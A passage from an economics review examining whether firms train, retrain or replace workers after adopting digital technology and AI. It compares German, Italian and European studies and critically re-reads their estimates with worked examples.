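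Workers can pay for a course more easily than for training time on the job, because the employer controls the working day. A clerk may be able to pay for an evening class in tax law but have no way to pay for supervised practice on the office's new system. A firm can promise training in return for low pay and then give the trainee ordinary work, and a court would find it hard to judge whether the promised mentoring took place. German apprenticeships have outside examinations and supervision partly for this reason.

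Workers value portable skills because they are useful to other employers, which is also why firms may hesitate to pay for them. The conflict is sharpest in reskilling, since a tax office gets no return if its clerk trains as a nurse. Brüll and colleagues showed tax advisors how automatable their occupations were, but this made no clear difference to their plans for general training such as part-time study. Employment protection and subsidies can change a firm's incentives, but a firm will seldom pay voluntarily for a skill it has no use for.

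### Make or buy

In the example, the firm could leave the clerk untrained. That may no longer be possible once software has taken over the clerk's old work. If it isn't, the firm has to choose between retraining the clerk and hiring someone who already has the skill. Economists call this a make-or-buy decision.

Suppose retraining a clerk costs €3,000 and replacing them costs €4,000 in advertising, interviews and severance pay. If the retrained clerk and the new hire would produce the same, earn the same and be equally likely to leave, retraining saves €1,000. The 40% chance of quitting that ruled out the course before doesn't affect this choice because it applies to both workers. It affects only whether the job is worth filling at all. Retraining loses its advantage if the clerk needs six months to learn what the new hire can do at once.

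In *Artificial intelligence adoption and workplace training*, Muehlemann (2025) argues that German firms adopting AI increasingly have to develop skills themselves because an ageing population leaves fewer people to hire. They can retrain existing staff through short courses or take on apprentices for the longer term. He expects apprentices to be attractive because teaching them a firm's AI tools from the start avoids the cost of retraining experienced workers. If so, a firm may invest in training apprentices without retraining existing staff whose tasks have changed.

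Cappelli (2004), in *Why Do Employers Retrain At-Risk Workers?*, studied which employers retrain people who would otherwise lose their jobs. In 1994 the US Census Bureau telephoned managers of private workplaces with more than 20 employees and asked whether they currently offered retraining to employees at risk of losing their jobs because of economic conditions. About 36% did. The analysis covers 1,458 workplaces and takes account of size, industry, union membership and other characteristics.

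The best predictors of retraining were ways of organising work that rely on cooperation. The odds of retraining were about 2.7 times as high at workplaces with a total quality management programme, which typically involves employees in solving problems together, and 2.2 times as high where staff had flexible working hours. They were also about 10% higher for every additional 10 percentage points of staff in self-managed teams. Cappelli's explanation is that dismissing people destroys working relationships that a new hire can't bring along, while retraining preserves them even when the old job-specific skills are obsolete. Losing these relationships adds to the cost of replacing someone in the make-or-buy calculation.

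Other explanations had less support. Workplaces that spent more on formal training, or that offered health insurance, family leave or profit-sharing, were no more likely to retrain people at risk. Spending on recruitment didn't predict retraining either, although firms should have more reason to retrain when hiring is expensive. That result is only weak evidence against the cost argument, because the survey measured recruitment spending as a share of all labour costs rather than the cost of each hire.

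A "no" in the survey could mean that nobody's job was at risk. Cappelli therefore repeated the analysis for 322 workplaces that had rising skill requirements and spare capacity. The results for teams and quality management remained, while the one for flexible hours became borderline. Among these workplaces, those that spent more on training were less likely to retrain people at risk, perhaps because hiring new people requires training too.

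The direction of cause is less certain, since the survey took place only once. Firms that already avoid dismissals may find it easier to introduce teams. Cappelli tested for this and reported no sign of it, but the published result pairs a very small test statistic with a *p*-value of 0.00. These are inconsistent, so one is presumably a misprint. Flexible hours are also an odd measure of working relationships, because they could equally reflect a considerate employer. A job at risk from "economic conditions" need not be at risk from technology. The study is good evidence that some firms have reasons of their own to retrain workers, but it doesn't show how often they do so after automating.

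### Keeping people able to take over from AI

Firms also influence skills through the work they leave to people. If software books every invoice, a clerk may gradually forget how to do it, and the office will struggle when the software fails. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm that decides how closely to involve workers in a task that AI usually does better. Involving them lowers output now but preserves skills for later, so it is an investment in training even without a formal course.

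The model has two periods. A worker's skill *s* and the AI's capability *α* are measured by how much of a standard workload each completes correctly, on a scale from 0 to 1. The AI fails with probability *π*, and the firm chooses a level of involvement *h* between 0 and 1. While the AI works, output is

*α* + *δh*(*s* − *α*)

where *δ* is the worker's influence on the result. If the AI completes 0.9 of the workload, the worker 0.6 and *δ* is 0.5, full involvement reduces output from 0.9 to 0.75. When the AI fails, output is 0.6, because the worker has to do everything alone.

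The worker's skill in the next period is

*s* + (1 − *π*)[*h*(*φπ* + *γ*) − *γ*](*α* − *s*)

where *φ* is the speed of learning and *γ* the speed of forgetting. Skill stays constant if *h* = *γ*/(*φπ* + *γ*). With the rates in one of the paper's illustrations, *φ* = 0.5 and *γ* = 0.3, the worker needs an involvement of 0.57 if the AI fails 45% of the time, but 0.86 if it fails 10% of the time. A more reliable AI gives people less practice, so the firm has to involve them more to keep their skills from declining. There is some evidence for this kind of loss. Singh and colleagues cite a study of experienced doctors whose unaided detection rate for a type of growth in colonoscopies fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they had routinely worked with AI.

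If workers can't leave, the firm involves them only so that they can take over when the AI fails. It focuses on the least skilled workers, who have the most to learn and whose extra skill adds least to the wage bill. As the AI becomes more reliable, the firm involves workers less. How well the AI performs when it works doesn't affect this decision, because the firm needs the workers' skill only when the AI fails.

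Singh and colleagues then let workers choose between two identical firms that pay the same market wage for a given skill. A firm can now attract workers by offering work that keeps them skilled, which gives it a reason to involve those just below the AI's skill level. Involving them reduces output less than involving less skilled workers, and they gain more from extra skill because wages in the model rise more steeply at higher skill levels. Among the workers whom the AI outperforms, the firm can therefore switch from involving the least skilled to involving the most skilled. A more capable AI now leads to more involvement, while a more reliable one can lead to more or less.

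Becker's argument applies as a special case, when workers care little about the skills a job would give them. Firms then gain few recruits by building skills and still lose those skills when workers leave. Singh and colleagues prove that, under further conditions, each firm in this case involves its workers no more than a firm whose workers can't leave, and usually less. In a numerical example, one of two identical firms involves its workers fully and the other not at all. The second earns slightly more per worker, 7.73 against 7.47, because it benefits from skills that its competitor has built. But the AI in that example fails 72% of the time in the first period and 48% in the second, and few offices would use such a system for their bookkeeping.

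The main result also has a narrower basis than it may seem. The shift towards skilled workers is clearest in the last period, but a firm whose workers can't leave would involve none of them then, so the comparison is with what such a firm does in the first period. The proof covers only an upper range of skills, and it shows involvement rising throughout that range only under further assumptions about wages and failure rates. Singh and colleagues have no data on firms and offer the result as a prediction to test.

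The largest omission in Singh and colleagues' model, as far as retraining is concerned, is dismissal. The model assumes that every worker is profitable to employ, so the firm never has to choose between maintaining a worker's skills and replacing them. It also assumes that workers can change employers but can't take a course on their own, and that everyone knows in advance how the AI will improve. Singh and colleagues suggest extending the model to more periods and to firms that compete on pay as well as on skills. Their main results held in a numerical check that let firms offer bonuses.

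## Do firms train more or less after adopting digital and automation technology?

Firms that use advanced technology spend more on training than firms that don't. In 2023, adopters in Europe and the US spent an average of €320 per employee, compared with €180 at other firms, according to Brunello and colleagues. But adopters are also larger, and large firms are more likely to train people. Researchers therefore have to follow the same firms over time to find out how adoption itself affects training. Brunello and colleagues did this and found that spending per employee fell after adoption, whereas two studies of Italian firms found that training increased.

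### Training budgets before and after adoption

Every year, the European Investment Bank surveys firms with at least five employees about their investments. The 2024 version of the paper by Brunello and colleagues uses this survey's data on 11,406 firms in 25 EU countries, the UK and the US for the financial years 2018 to 2023. Interviewers ask a senior manager about four technologies chosen for the firm's sector. They ask both manufacturers and service firms about the internet of things (devices that communicate without human help) and big data or AI. They also ask manufacturers about 3D printing and robotics, and service firms about virtual reality and online platforms.

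A firm counts as an adopter if it uses any of the four technologies in any part of its business. A hotel that finds guests through an online platform and a factory organised entirely around robots therefore count equally as adopters. Among service firms in 2023, 45% used platforms and 16% used big data or AI. The only services in the survey are trade, hotels and restaurants, so the data exclude tax offices.

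Brunello and colleagues used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in training spending at adopters with the change at non-adopters over the same years. As an invented example, suppose spending per employee falls from €240 to €230 at adopters and rises from €180 to €200 at non-adopters. The estimated effect is then −€30. The estimate can be negative even when adopters' spending grows, if it grows by less than non-adopters' spending.

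The estimates below are relative to the last year before adoption, and spending is adjusted for inflation.

| Years since adoption | Spending per employee, all firms | Share of firms that train | Spending per employee, firms that train |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| −3 | −€24 | −4.4 points | +€3 |
| −2 | −€16 | −0.7 points | −€7 |
| 0 | −€4 | +4.2 points | −€32 |
| 1 | −€18 | +4.3 points | −€57 |
| 2 | −€27 | +5.5 points | −€76 |
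| 3 | −€33 | +7.4 points | −€87 |
| 4 | −€15 | +6.7 points | −€70 |
| 5 | −€35 | +6.1 points | −€90 |

Firms spent an average of €238 per employee on training before adoption. This spending fell by 11.3% after two years and by 13.8% after three. Brunello and colleagues kept these figures in the version published in 2026. Both declines are statistically significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard, and none of the other estimates for all firms is significant.

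The evidence is stronger for two larger changes that partly offset each other. After adoption, more firms provide training (the extensive margin), but those that do spend less per employee (the intensive margin). Both changes are significant at the 5% level in every year from adoption onwards. Before adoption, 47.4% of firms provided training, and they spent an average of €501 per employee. This average counts all employees, trained or not, because the survey doesn't record how many people took part or for how long.

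A change in timing could produce the same pattern. If a firm switches from spending €500 per employee every other year to spending €250 every year, it trains twice as often but spends the same in total. The changes in the share of firms that train and in their spending per employee also imply a smaller fall in total spending than the direct estimate does. After three years, 54.8% of firms would train and spend €414 per employee, which averages €227 per employee across all firms. That is about €11 less than before adoption, compared with €33 less in the direct estimate. The estimates come from different samples and the gap is within the margin of error, but it is another reason not to put much weight on the exact size of the fall.

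The size of the fall also depends on the starting year. Relative to other firms, future adopters spent €24 less three years before adoption than in the last year before it, a difference nearly as large as the fall afterwards. Measured from three years before adoption, spending three years after it is only €9 lower. Brunello and colleagues conclude that adopters and other firms were on parallel trends, because none of the differences before adoption are significant. Firms may train people in preparation for new technology and then return to normal, or the high year may be chance. Spending at the firms that train shows no such peak, so its fall is more convincing than the fall in total spending.

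Many firms already used some technology at their first interview, but in their main analysis Brunello and colleagues treat the year of that interview as the year of adoption. A manufacturer that had used robots since 2010 could appear as a new adopter in 2019. When they repeated the analysis without these firms, which removed more than half of the observations, they still found a rise in the share of firms that train. Total spending was €30 lower after one year, €8 lower after two and €6 lower after three, and the last two estimates are not significant. They describe the results as qualitatively unchanged, which is fair for the share of firms that train but overstated for total spending.

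### How large is a fall of 1.7%?

The 2023 version of the paper seems to report a much smaller effect. It covers 7,899 firms for the financial years 2018 to 2020, and Brunello and colleagues put the fall in training investment per employee at 1.3% to 1.7%. Taken literally, that would be about €3 to €4 a year for a firm with average spending of €240. The real figure is several times larger, because the outcome in the regression is the change in

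ln(1 + *t*)

where *t* is training spending per employee. Adding one lets the analysis include firms that spend nothing, since the logarithm of zero does not exist. But a coefficient of −0.017 then means that 1 + *t* falls by about 1.7%, and what this implies for *t* depends on its unit.

The tables give training spending in thousands of euros, so at the average of €240, 1 + *t* is 1.24. A 1.7% fall in 1.24 is 0.021, or €21, which is about 9% of average spending. The lower coefficient of −0.013 implies a fall of €16, or about 7%. If the regression used euros instead, −0.017 would imply a fall of only €4. The paper does not state which unit the regression used, but the precision of the estimates suggests thousands. In euros, the outcome would rise by more than 6 when a firm went from no training to €476 per employee, the average among firms that trained. With firms starting and stopping training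 in this way, a standard error as small as the reported 0.006 would be very unlikely.

The two versions' estimates are therefore closer than their headline figures suggest, at roughly 7% to 9% in one and 11% to 14% in the other. The 2024 version avoids the problem by using spending instead of its logarithm.

### Less per person, more in total?

Brunello and colleagues argue in the 2023 version that cheaper technology reduces training per employee but increases a firm's total stock of training. In their model, firms use more of the technology, produce more and hire enough people to outweigh the fall in training per employee.

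The measured changes do not support the second half of this argument, that total training rises. A firm that spends €240 on training for each of its 100 employees spends €24,000 in total. If spending per employee falls to €219, the firm needs about 110 employees to keep the same total. Even with the smaller fall of €16, it needs 107. But employment at firms using the technologies grew by only 0.4% to 0.6% more than at other firms, and this difference was not statistically significant. With 101 employees at €219 each, total spending falls to about €22,100. The claim that total training rises therefore depends on the model's prediction about employment, and the 2024 version leaves that model out.

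A firm's total training spending matters less to an individual employee than whether that employee gets trained. If a firm hires ten people and trains them, its training budget grows, but this doesn't help a warehouse worker whose tasks have changed and who gets no course.

### Is training worth less once the technology is in place?

Brunello and colleagues also tested whether technology and training are substitutes. They estimated how a firm's value added (its output minus the materials it buys) depends on its workers, capital, technology and training. They measured training as the firm's accumulated past spending on it, reduced by 17% a year to account for skills fading or people leaving.

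The main difficulty is that well-run firms may produce more for reasons that don't appear in the data, and may also train more. To deal with this, Brunello and colleagues used firms' purchases of materials as a proxy for their productivity, assuming that more productive firms buy more.

In the 2024 version, an extra €1,000 of training stock per employee is associated with about 5.6% more value added at firms without the technologies, but only about 3.3% more at firms with them. The gain is also smaller in euros, even though adopters produce more to begin with. If a firm would produce €100,000 with neither the extra training nor the technologies, the training alone adds about €5,800. With the technologies, output starts at about €112,700 and the training adds about €3,800. Training therefore still raises output after adoption, but by only roughly two thirds as much.

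This fits the fall in spending, but the lower return may have another cause. By 2023, adopters had accumulated €1,590 of training per employee, compared with €920 at other firms. The equation rests on the assumption that every further €1,000 adds the same percentage to output. If the most useful courses come first, adopters would get less from additional training because they have had more of it, and the estimated effect of the technology would wrongly include this difference.

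Brunello and colleagues checked whether cheaper courses alone could explain the smaller budgets, using Italian firms for which they had both training spending and the number of people trained. Changes in spending per employee and changes in the share of employees trained had a correlation of 0.64. If prices explained all changes in spending, the correlation should have been close to zero. But this result covers Italian firms in general, so it does not show what happened at those that had just adopted technology. In the 2023 version, they found a more direct sign of less training in the European Labour Force Survey, where the share of workers in training fell in the countries and sectors where firms had taken up more of the technologies.

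Neither test measures how much people learn from each other at work, which takes up work time but seldom appears in a training budget. Brunello and colleagues suggest that the tasks left after adoption may involve more communication and social contact, which people often learn informally.

### Employment protection and public money

A firm that can't easily dismiss people whose tasks it has automated has more reason to retrain them. To test this in the 2023 version, Brunello and colleagues divided countries by whether dismissal was harder or easier than in the median country in 2015, and estimated the effect of technology on training separately for each group. They did the same for public spending on training as a share of GDP.

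| Group of countries | Coefficient | Change for a firm spending €240 per employee |
|---|---:|---:|
| Weak employment protection | −0.020 | −€25 |
| Strong employment protection | +0.003 | +€4 |
| Low public spending on training | −0.016 | −€20 |
| High public spending on training | +0.020 | +€25 |

Brunello and colleagues give the coefficients as percentages, such as −2% and +0.3%, but these need the same conversion as the 1.7% above. The increase under high public spending is statistically significant, but the increase under strong employment protection is not and is best read as no change.

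The differences between the groups are probably not due to chance, since the gap between the two coefficients is more than twice its standard error for employment protection and almost four times for public spending. Their cause is much harder to establish, because countries that protect jobs or fund training also differ from others in their industries, unions, schools and wealth, any of which could affect how firms respond to technology. The comparison also covers only a small number of countries, even if each contains many firms. Reforms would provide better evidence. If one country made dismissals harder and a similar one did not, researchers could compare how adopters' training changed in each.

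The two splits also overlap, as the countries that appear in both of them show.

| | Strong employment protection | Weak employment protection |
|---|---|---|
| High public spending on training | Finland, France, Italy, Luxembourg, Portugal | Austria, Denmark, Germany |
| Low public spending on training | Belgium, Czechia, Greece, Latvia, Lithuania, Netherlands, Sweden | Estonia, Hungary, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Spain |

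Germany falls into the weak-protection group with the UK and the US, though few German employers would see it as belonging there. The split by public spending omits the UK and the US. Austria, Denmark and Germany would be the most informative countries for separating the two explanations. If training held up there after adoption, public spending would seem to matter more than job protection, and if training fell, job protection would seem to matter more. Brunello and colleagues did not report results for the four combinations of job protection and public spending.

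Brunello and colleagues do not repeat either split in the 2024 version, but one of their checks fits poorly with the result on public money. When they dropped the countries of Central and Eastern Europe, which make up eight of the fourteen in the low-spending group, the estimate three years after adoption went from −€33 to −€67. If training falls mainly where the state spends little, the fall should have become smaller. Western firms spend more on training, so a larger fall in euros need not be larger in percentage terms. Still, this is a reason to repeat the public-spending split on the longer data before basing policy on it.

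A subsidy might work by lowering the firm's share of the cost. In the earlier example of a €3,000 course from which the firm would recover only €2,000, a €1,000 grant lets it break even. But the measure of public spending includes training for the unemployed as well as grants to employers, so firms in work-rich industries may receive little of it even when the figure is high.

The state can also give training money directly to workers. In France, everyone in the labour force has a personal training account that they keep when they change jobs. In 2021 and 2022, more than 1.6 million of about 30 million people used theirs each year, though people with little education remained hard to reach. Brunello and colleagues suggest such accounts as a response to firms spending less on training. They add that if training and technology are substitutes, successful training policies could slow the adoption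 of technology, because it adds less to output where workers are better trained.

### Italian firms that train more

The evidence for more training comes largely from a survey of Italian firms by INAPP, a public research institute. In *Digital technologies, labor market flows and training*, Cirillo, Mina and Ricci (2024) linked the survey to administrative records of all the firms' hires and departures. They compared firms that invested in at least one of five technologies between 2015 and 2017 with firms that invested in none. The technologies were the internet of things, robotics, big data, augmented reality and cybersecurity. In the 2018 survey, 29% of firms had invested in at least one. Cybersecurity was by far the most common, at 26%, while fewer than 3% had invested in robotics.

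Between the 2010 and 2018 surveys, the share of employees who received training rose by 3.3 percentage points more at investing firms than at the others. The hiring rate rose by 1.8 points more, and the separation rate rose by 1.5 points less. Cirillo and colleagues conclude that firms train their staff and hire new people at the same time. Some of the additional training may therefore have gone to new hires. If every additional hire took a course, those hires would account for about half of the 3.3-point difference.

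However, most of these differences had appeared before the firms invested.

| Change at investing firms relative to others | 2010 to 2014 | 2010 to 2018 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Firm trains anyone | +3.7 points | +5.2 points |
| Share of employees trained | +2.6 points | +3.3 points |
| Hiring rate | +1.3 points | +1.8 points |
| Separation rate | −1.0 points | −1.5 points |

The investments took place between 2015 and 2017, so they can't have caused the 2.6 points of the 3.3-point difference that had already appeared by 2014. Measured from 2014, the share of employees trained rose by less than one point more at investing firms. Cirillo and colleagues treat the earlier differences as compatible with parallel trends because most of them are not statistically significant, although the difference in whether a firm trains anyone is significant at the 10% level. But an estimate can be insignificant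 because it is imprecise, and 2.6 points is a large part of the result. Matching each investing firm with a similar one, based on their characteristics in 2010, gives much the same results, but it doesn't rule out that the investing firms were already on a different path.

The study also finds higher spending on training. The coefficient of 0.29 is a change in the logarithm of spending, not the €30 per employee that Cirillo and colleagues report. The average of the logarithm is below 2, whereas a firm spending €100 per employee would have a value of about 4.6, so the average apparently includes firms that don't train, counted as zero. If an additional 5.2% of firms went from spending nothing to spending €100 per employee, this alone would raise the average by 0.24. Most of the increase could therefore come from firms that began to train, as Brunello and colleagues also found, rather than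 from higher spending by firms that already trained.

*Digital Technologies and Firms' Employment and Training* (Caselli, Fourrier-Nicolai and colleagues, 2024) uses the same survey but a different method. It separates robotics, which it calls operational technology, from information technologies such as big data, the internet of things and cybersecurity. Of the roughly 9,380 firms in the sample, 8% had invested in robotics and 42% in information technology.

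A firm that expects to grow may both buy technology and train people, so a simple comparison could mistake the effect of growth for that of technology. Caselli and colleagues therefore looked for something that makes firms invest but has no other effect on their staffing. They combined the worldwide growth in patents for each technology, matched to the industries that use it, with each firm's earlier mix of manual and office workers. Patent growth is a proxy for improvements in the technology, and the mix of workers is a proxy for how much a firm can benefit from them. The estimates apply to firms that invest because the technology has improved, and the effect on other firms could differ.

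Firms that invested in information technology became more likely to offer IT training, and those that invested in robotics became more likely to offer technical training for specific tasks. This is evidence that firms adapt the content of training to the technology they buy, which training budgets alone can't show. But the result doesn't show how many people took part or how much the firm spent on each of them. For example, a firm that adds a short course on recognising fraudulent emails after buying security software also counts as offering more IT training.

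Information technology also raised employment growth by 23% over three years in this study, while robotics had no significant effect. With an increase of that size, total training spending would rise even if spending per employee fell by a tenth. But a simple comparison of the same firms gives an increase of only about 3%, in which case total spending would fall. Caselli and colleagues attribute the gap between the two estimates to investment by firms that would otherwise have grown slowly.

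Robotics also shifted employment from permanent to temporary contracts, while information technology reduced the share of temporary workers and increased the share of apprentices. Because temporary workers typically get less training, robotics could lower average training per worker even at firms that offer more technical courses.

Outside Italy, Gathmann and colleagues surveyed German firms during the pandemic and found that those adopting digital technology had greater training needs in areas such as IT and leadership, according to Brunello and colleagues. That suggests technology and training are complements, but a firm can need training without providing it. Sieben and colleagues instead measured participation in training, at call centres in 14 countries between 2003 and 2006. Participation was higher in centres that used more information technology, though not for every type.

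### Can both findings be right?

The studies disagree much less once we separate participation from spending. Brunello and colleagues, Cirillo and colleagues, and Caselli and colleagues all find that more firms train, or that more firms offer a particular kind of training. Only Brunello and colleagues show what happens to spending at firms that already train. Suppose a factory with 100 employees used to send ten of them on a €1,500 course and now gives fifty of them a €100 online course. The share of employees trained rises from 10% to 50%, but spending falls from €150 to €50 per employee, and someone who needed the €1,500 course would be worse off.

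Timing may explain some of the remaining difference. The Italian surveys measured training at most about two years after the investment, when firms are still introducing the technology. In the European data, total spending had hardly changed in the year of adoption either, and the largest estimates come later. But an initial round of courses can't explain the whole pattern, since the share of firms that train was still 6 percentage points higher five years after adoption.

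Better management is a plausible explanation for the Italian results. In the European survey, firms with a formal system for monitoring their business were 17 percentage points more likely to be adopters, after accounting for size and sector. If such firms were also expanding their training for other reasons, comparing adopters with non-adopters would make technology look better for training than it is. The differences that appeared in Italy before 2015 fit this explanation. But it can't explain why Brunello and colleagues found lower spending, because the bias would work in the opposite direction. In the 2023 version, they calculated that unobserved differences between firms would have to matter about six times as much as the observed ones to account for their result.

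The type of technology only partly explains the differences in results. In the 2024 version, the fall in spending comes from AI, the internet of things, platforms and virtual reality. Two years after adoption, these had lowered spending by €37 per employee, while robots, drones and 3D printers had raised it by a statistically insignificant €12. This would fit Hellsten and colleagues' study of Danish firms, in which production workers took slightly more courses after their firms bought new machinery. But when Brunello and colleagues estimated the return to training in the 2023 version, robots, drones and 3D printers appeared to reduce it at least as much as the other technologies did. And in Italy, information technology led to more IT courses.

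The country may matter more. Italy has both strong employment protection and high public spending on training by the classification in the 2023 version, so Brunello and colleagues would expect adopters there to keep training. Italian firms could train more after adoption while firms in Poland or Spain train less. The Italian government also introduced tax incentives for investment in these technologies in 2016 and 2017, which may have led firms to buy technology they would not otherwise have bought.

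Little of this evidence concerns generative AI. The Italian studies cover technology that firms bought by 2017, and the data in the 2023 version end in 2020. The 2024 version includes data from 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, but its survey groups AI with big data analytics, so it can't distinguish a firm that has just given its staff a chatbot from one that has analysed its sales data for years.

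## Do firms that adopt AI train more or less?

The most detailed evidence on AI itself comes from a yearly survey of German firms, but two analyses of it reached opposite results. Muehlemann's working paper *AI Adoption and Workplace Training* (2024), which covers 2019 to 2021, found that firms became 3.9 percentage points less likely to offer continuing training after adopting AI. Muehlemann's 2025 article, which adds two years of data and uses a different method, found that they became 4.1 percentage points more likely to offer it.

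Both analyses use BIBB's panel, which covers roughly 3,000 firms in a typical year. Since 2019, BIBB has asked firms which digital technologies they use for "production, work, and business processes". One option is AI and machine learning, with deep learning and pattern recognition as examples. BIBB counts a firm as offering continuing training if any employee other than an apprentice attended a course, seminar or workshop that the firm supported with money or time off. This includes a five-person office that sends one person to one seminar, but not an office where colleagues only show each other how to use a new program.

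### Adopters already trained more

Between 2019 and 2021, 73.3% of firms using AI offered continuing training, compared with 61.4% of other firms. They also trained a larger share of their employees, 44.2% against 34.9%. The 12-point gap in the share of firms offering training may not be due to AI, because the two groups differed in other ways. Firms using AI paid higher wages, had more staff in high-skilled tasks and were more likely to have increased their sales (46.6% against 32.2%).

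The larger share of big firms among AI adopters explains less than one point of the 12-point gap. Of firms with at least 200 employees, 93% offered training and nearly 10% used AI, compared with 62% and under 4% of smaller firms. But the survey's figures imply that these large firms make up only about 1% of all German firms and 3% of those using AI. Size differences among smaller firms, such as between those with 5 and 50 employees, may explain more of the gap.

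Training can also make adoption easier. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 US financial executives in late 2025 for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. Those whose firms had not invested in AI named an untrained workforce as one of the main reasons. If firms with well-trained staff are the first to adopt, adopters will train more than other firms even if AI has no effect on training.

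### Comparing firms with themselves

The working paper deals with lasting differences between firms by using firm and year fixed effects:

training = firm effect + year effect + *β* × AI use + error

The firm effect controls for whatever stays the same about a firm, such as a long-standing habit of training people, and the year effect controls for what happens to all firms at once, such as a lockdown. The coefficient *β* measures how a firm's training differs between years with and without AI, after allowing for the general trend.

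Suppose, hypothetically, that 80 of 100 future adopters offer training in 2019 and 70 do so in 2020, after they have started using AI. Among 100 other firms, the number falls from 60 to 54. Adopters are still 16 points more likely to train in 2020. But their share has fallen by 10 points, whereas it would have fallen by 6 if they had followed the same trend as the other firms, so the estimated effect of AI is −4 points. In the same way, the same three years of German data can show both a raw gap of +12 points and an estimated effect of −3.9.

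The method has a weakness when firms adopt in different years, because it partly uses earlier adopters as a comparison group for later ones. Suppose three firms train the following percentages of their staff:

| Invented firm | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A, adopts AI in 2020 | 50 | 52 | 60 |
| B, adopts AI in 2021 | 50 | 50 | 52 |
| C, never adopts | 50 | 50 | 50 |

AI raises training by 2 points in the first year and 10 in the second, so the average over the three observations after adoption is 4.7 points. A fixed-effects regression estimates only 2 points. Firm B's training rises by 2 points in 2021, but it appears to fall when compared with firm A's, which rises by 8.

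The 2025 article avoids this problem with staggered difference-in-differences. It groups adopters by the year *g* in which they started using AI and calculates a separate effect for each group in each later year *t*:

effect(*g*, *t*) = change in training from *g* − 1 to *t* among firms that adopted in year *g* − change over the same period among firms that never adopted

In the example, this gives 2 and 10 for firm A and 2 for firm B, which average to the correct 4.7. The article's preferred version also allows trends to differ by industry, by firm size and by whether a collective wage agreement covers the firm.

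This method assumes that a firm keeps using AI once it has started. Muehlemann therefore left out firms that stopped, so the results apply only to firms that kept using it.

| | 2024 working paper | 2025 article |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 2019–2021 | 2019–2023 |
| Method | Firm and year fixed effects | Staggered difference-in-differences |
| Firms that stopped using AI | Included | Left out |
| Firm offers continuing training | −3.9 points | +4.1 points |
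| Share of employees in continuing training | +0.6 points (not significant) | +1.9 points (not significant) |
| New apprentices at firms that take any | +10% | +14% |
| High-skilled share of new hires | +3.5 points | No significant change |
| Separation rate | −1.1 points (weak evidence) | No significant change |

### Why the result changed sign

Neither estimate for continuing training is very secure. Each is about two standard errors from zero, and without the industry trends the article's estimate is significant only at the 10% level. Both also rest on few firms. In the 2020 survey 240 firms used AI, and 3.9% of those is about nine firms. Still, the two estimates are 8 points apart and come from overlapping data, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

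The change of method probably matters least. Earlier adopters can distort a fixed-effects estimate only to the extent that they serve as a comparison group, and about 92% of the working paper's observations come from firms that weren't using AI. Muehlemann also ran a fixed-effects analysis on the longer panel, including firms that later stopped using AI. The estimates point in the same direction as the article's main results, though the text gives a figure only for apprentices.

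Leaving out firms that stopped using AI could matter more, because stopping was common. In 2020, 1.6% of small and medium-sized firms started using AI and 2.0% stopped. In 2021, 1.9% started and 2.3% stopped. Since about 4% used AI in 2019, roughly half of those users had apparently given it up a year later. Some of these firms may have been experimenting, while in others a different manager may have answered the same question differently. The working paper's estimate therefore depends about as much on firms abandoning AI as on firms adopting it.

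Firms that teach people to use AI may also be more likely to keep using it. If so, leaving out firms that stopped would make adoption look better for training than it is. Muehlemann found that firms did not change their training when they stopped using AI, which is reassuring, but this doesn't show whether those firms had trained fewer people when they started using it.

The additional years are the most likely explanation. In the working paper, every observation of a new adopter comes from 2020 or 2021, during the pandemic. Among firms without AI, the share offering continuing training fell from 69% in 2019 to 50% in 2021, then recovered to 62% in 2023. Year effects remove this general fall, but not any extra fall at adopters, which may have had more courses to cancel. Muehlemann checked whether the pandemic had hit adopters harder and found that about a third of firms in each group had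 put staff on short-time work. But short-time work measures lost business, and a busy firm could have cancelled its courses too.

The working paper's data also end just before 2022, when 84.5% of firms using AI offered continuing training, compared with 51.5% of other firms. That gap of 33 points was far larger than in the other years, when it ranged from 6 to 16 points. The group of AI users changes from year to year, so the jump isn't an effect of AI, but it shows how much one year can matter in so small a group.

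BIBB also changed its question about AI. The 2019 survey listed AI as a single item, while the 2020 and 2021 surveys had separate items for physical work, such as maintenance, and non-physical work, such as marketing. A firm that already used AI in marketing might have overlooked the general item in 2019 and ticked the specific one in 2020, which would make it look like a new adopter. In one of the working paper's checks, Muehlemann added each firm's AI use in the following year to the regression. This excluded observations from 2021, the last year of data, and the estimated fall in training grew to 7.9 points. Much of the decline may therefore have occurred between 2019 and 2020, when both the question and the economy changed.

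Applying the newer method to 2019–2021 alone would help separate these explanations. Until then, the article deserves more weight, at least for firms that keep using AI. But its results vary by year of adoption. Continuing training increased among firms that adopted AI in 2020 and 2022 and did not change among those that adopted it in 2021 and 2023.

Neither analysis found a significant change in the share of employees who take part in training. The article's margin of error runs from about −2 to +6 percentage points, so AI adoption could have left participation unchanged or raised it noticeably, but a large fall is unlikely. Muehlemann studied participation rather than spending, so German firms could also have followed the pattern that Brunello and colleagues found for digital technologies in general, in which more firms train but spend less per employee.

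### Who gets the training

The share of employees in training hardly changed, but in the 2025 article, the share of trainees who perform high-skilled tasks rose gradually after adoption. The increase was statistically significant after two years and reached 9.5 percentage points after three. The working paper found no such shift, but it could follow new adopters only into the year after adoption.

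The three-year figure comes from few firms. BIBB first asked about AI in 2019, so the earliest new adopters it could identify were in 2020. Only firms that adopted AI that year and still used it in 2023 can count towards the figure. The 2023 survey includes just 181 firms using AI, regardless of when they started. Averaged over all the years after adoption, the high-skilled share of trainees rose by 1.7 percentage points, which is not significant.

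Muehlemann interprets the shift as firms moving training resources away from people with simpler tasks. These people already received little training, making up about 15% of employees in the panel but only 4% of trainees between 2019 and 2021. But one group's share of trainees can rise without another group receiving less training. If a firm trains ten people who do skilled tasks and ten who do high-skilled tasks, then trains five more who do high-skilled tasks, the high-skilled share rises from 50% to 60% while the number of trainees in skilled tasks stays at ten.

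The share of employees in high-skilled tasks at firms using AI also rose, from 38.2% in 2022 to 52.6% in 2023, partly because the group of firms using AI changed. These employees made up 51.4% of trainees in 2023, close to their share of the staff. At least some of the shift in training may therefore be due to the change in who works at these firms.

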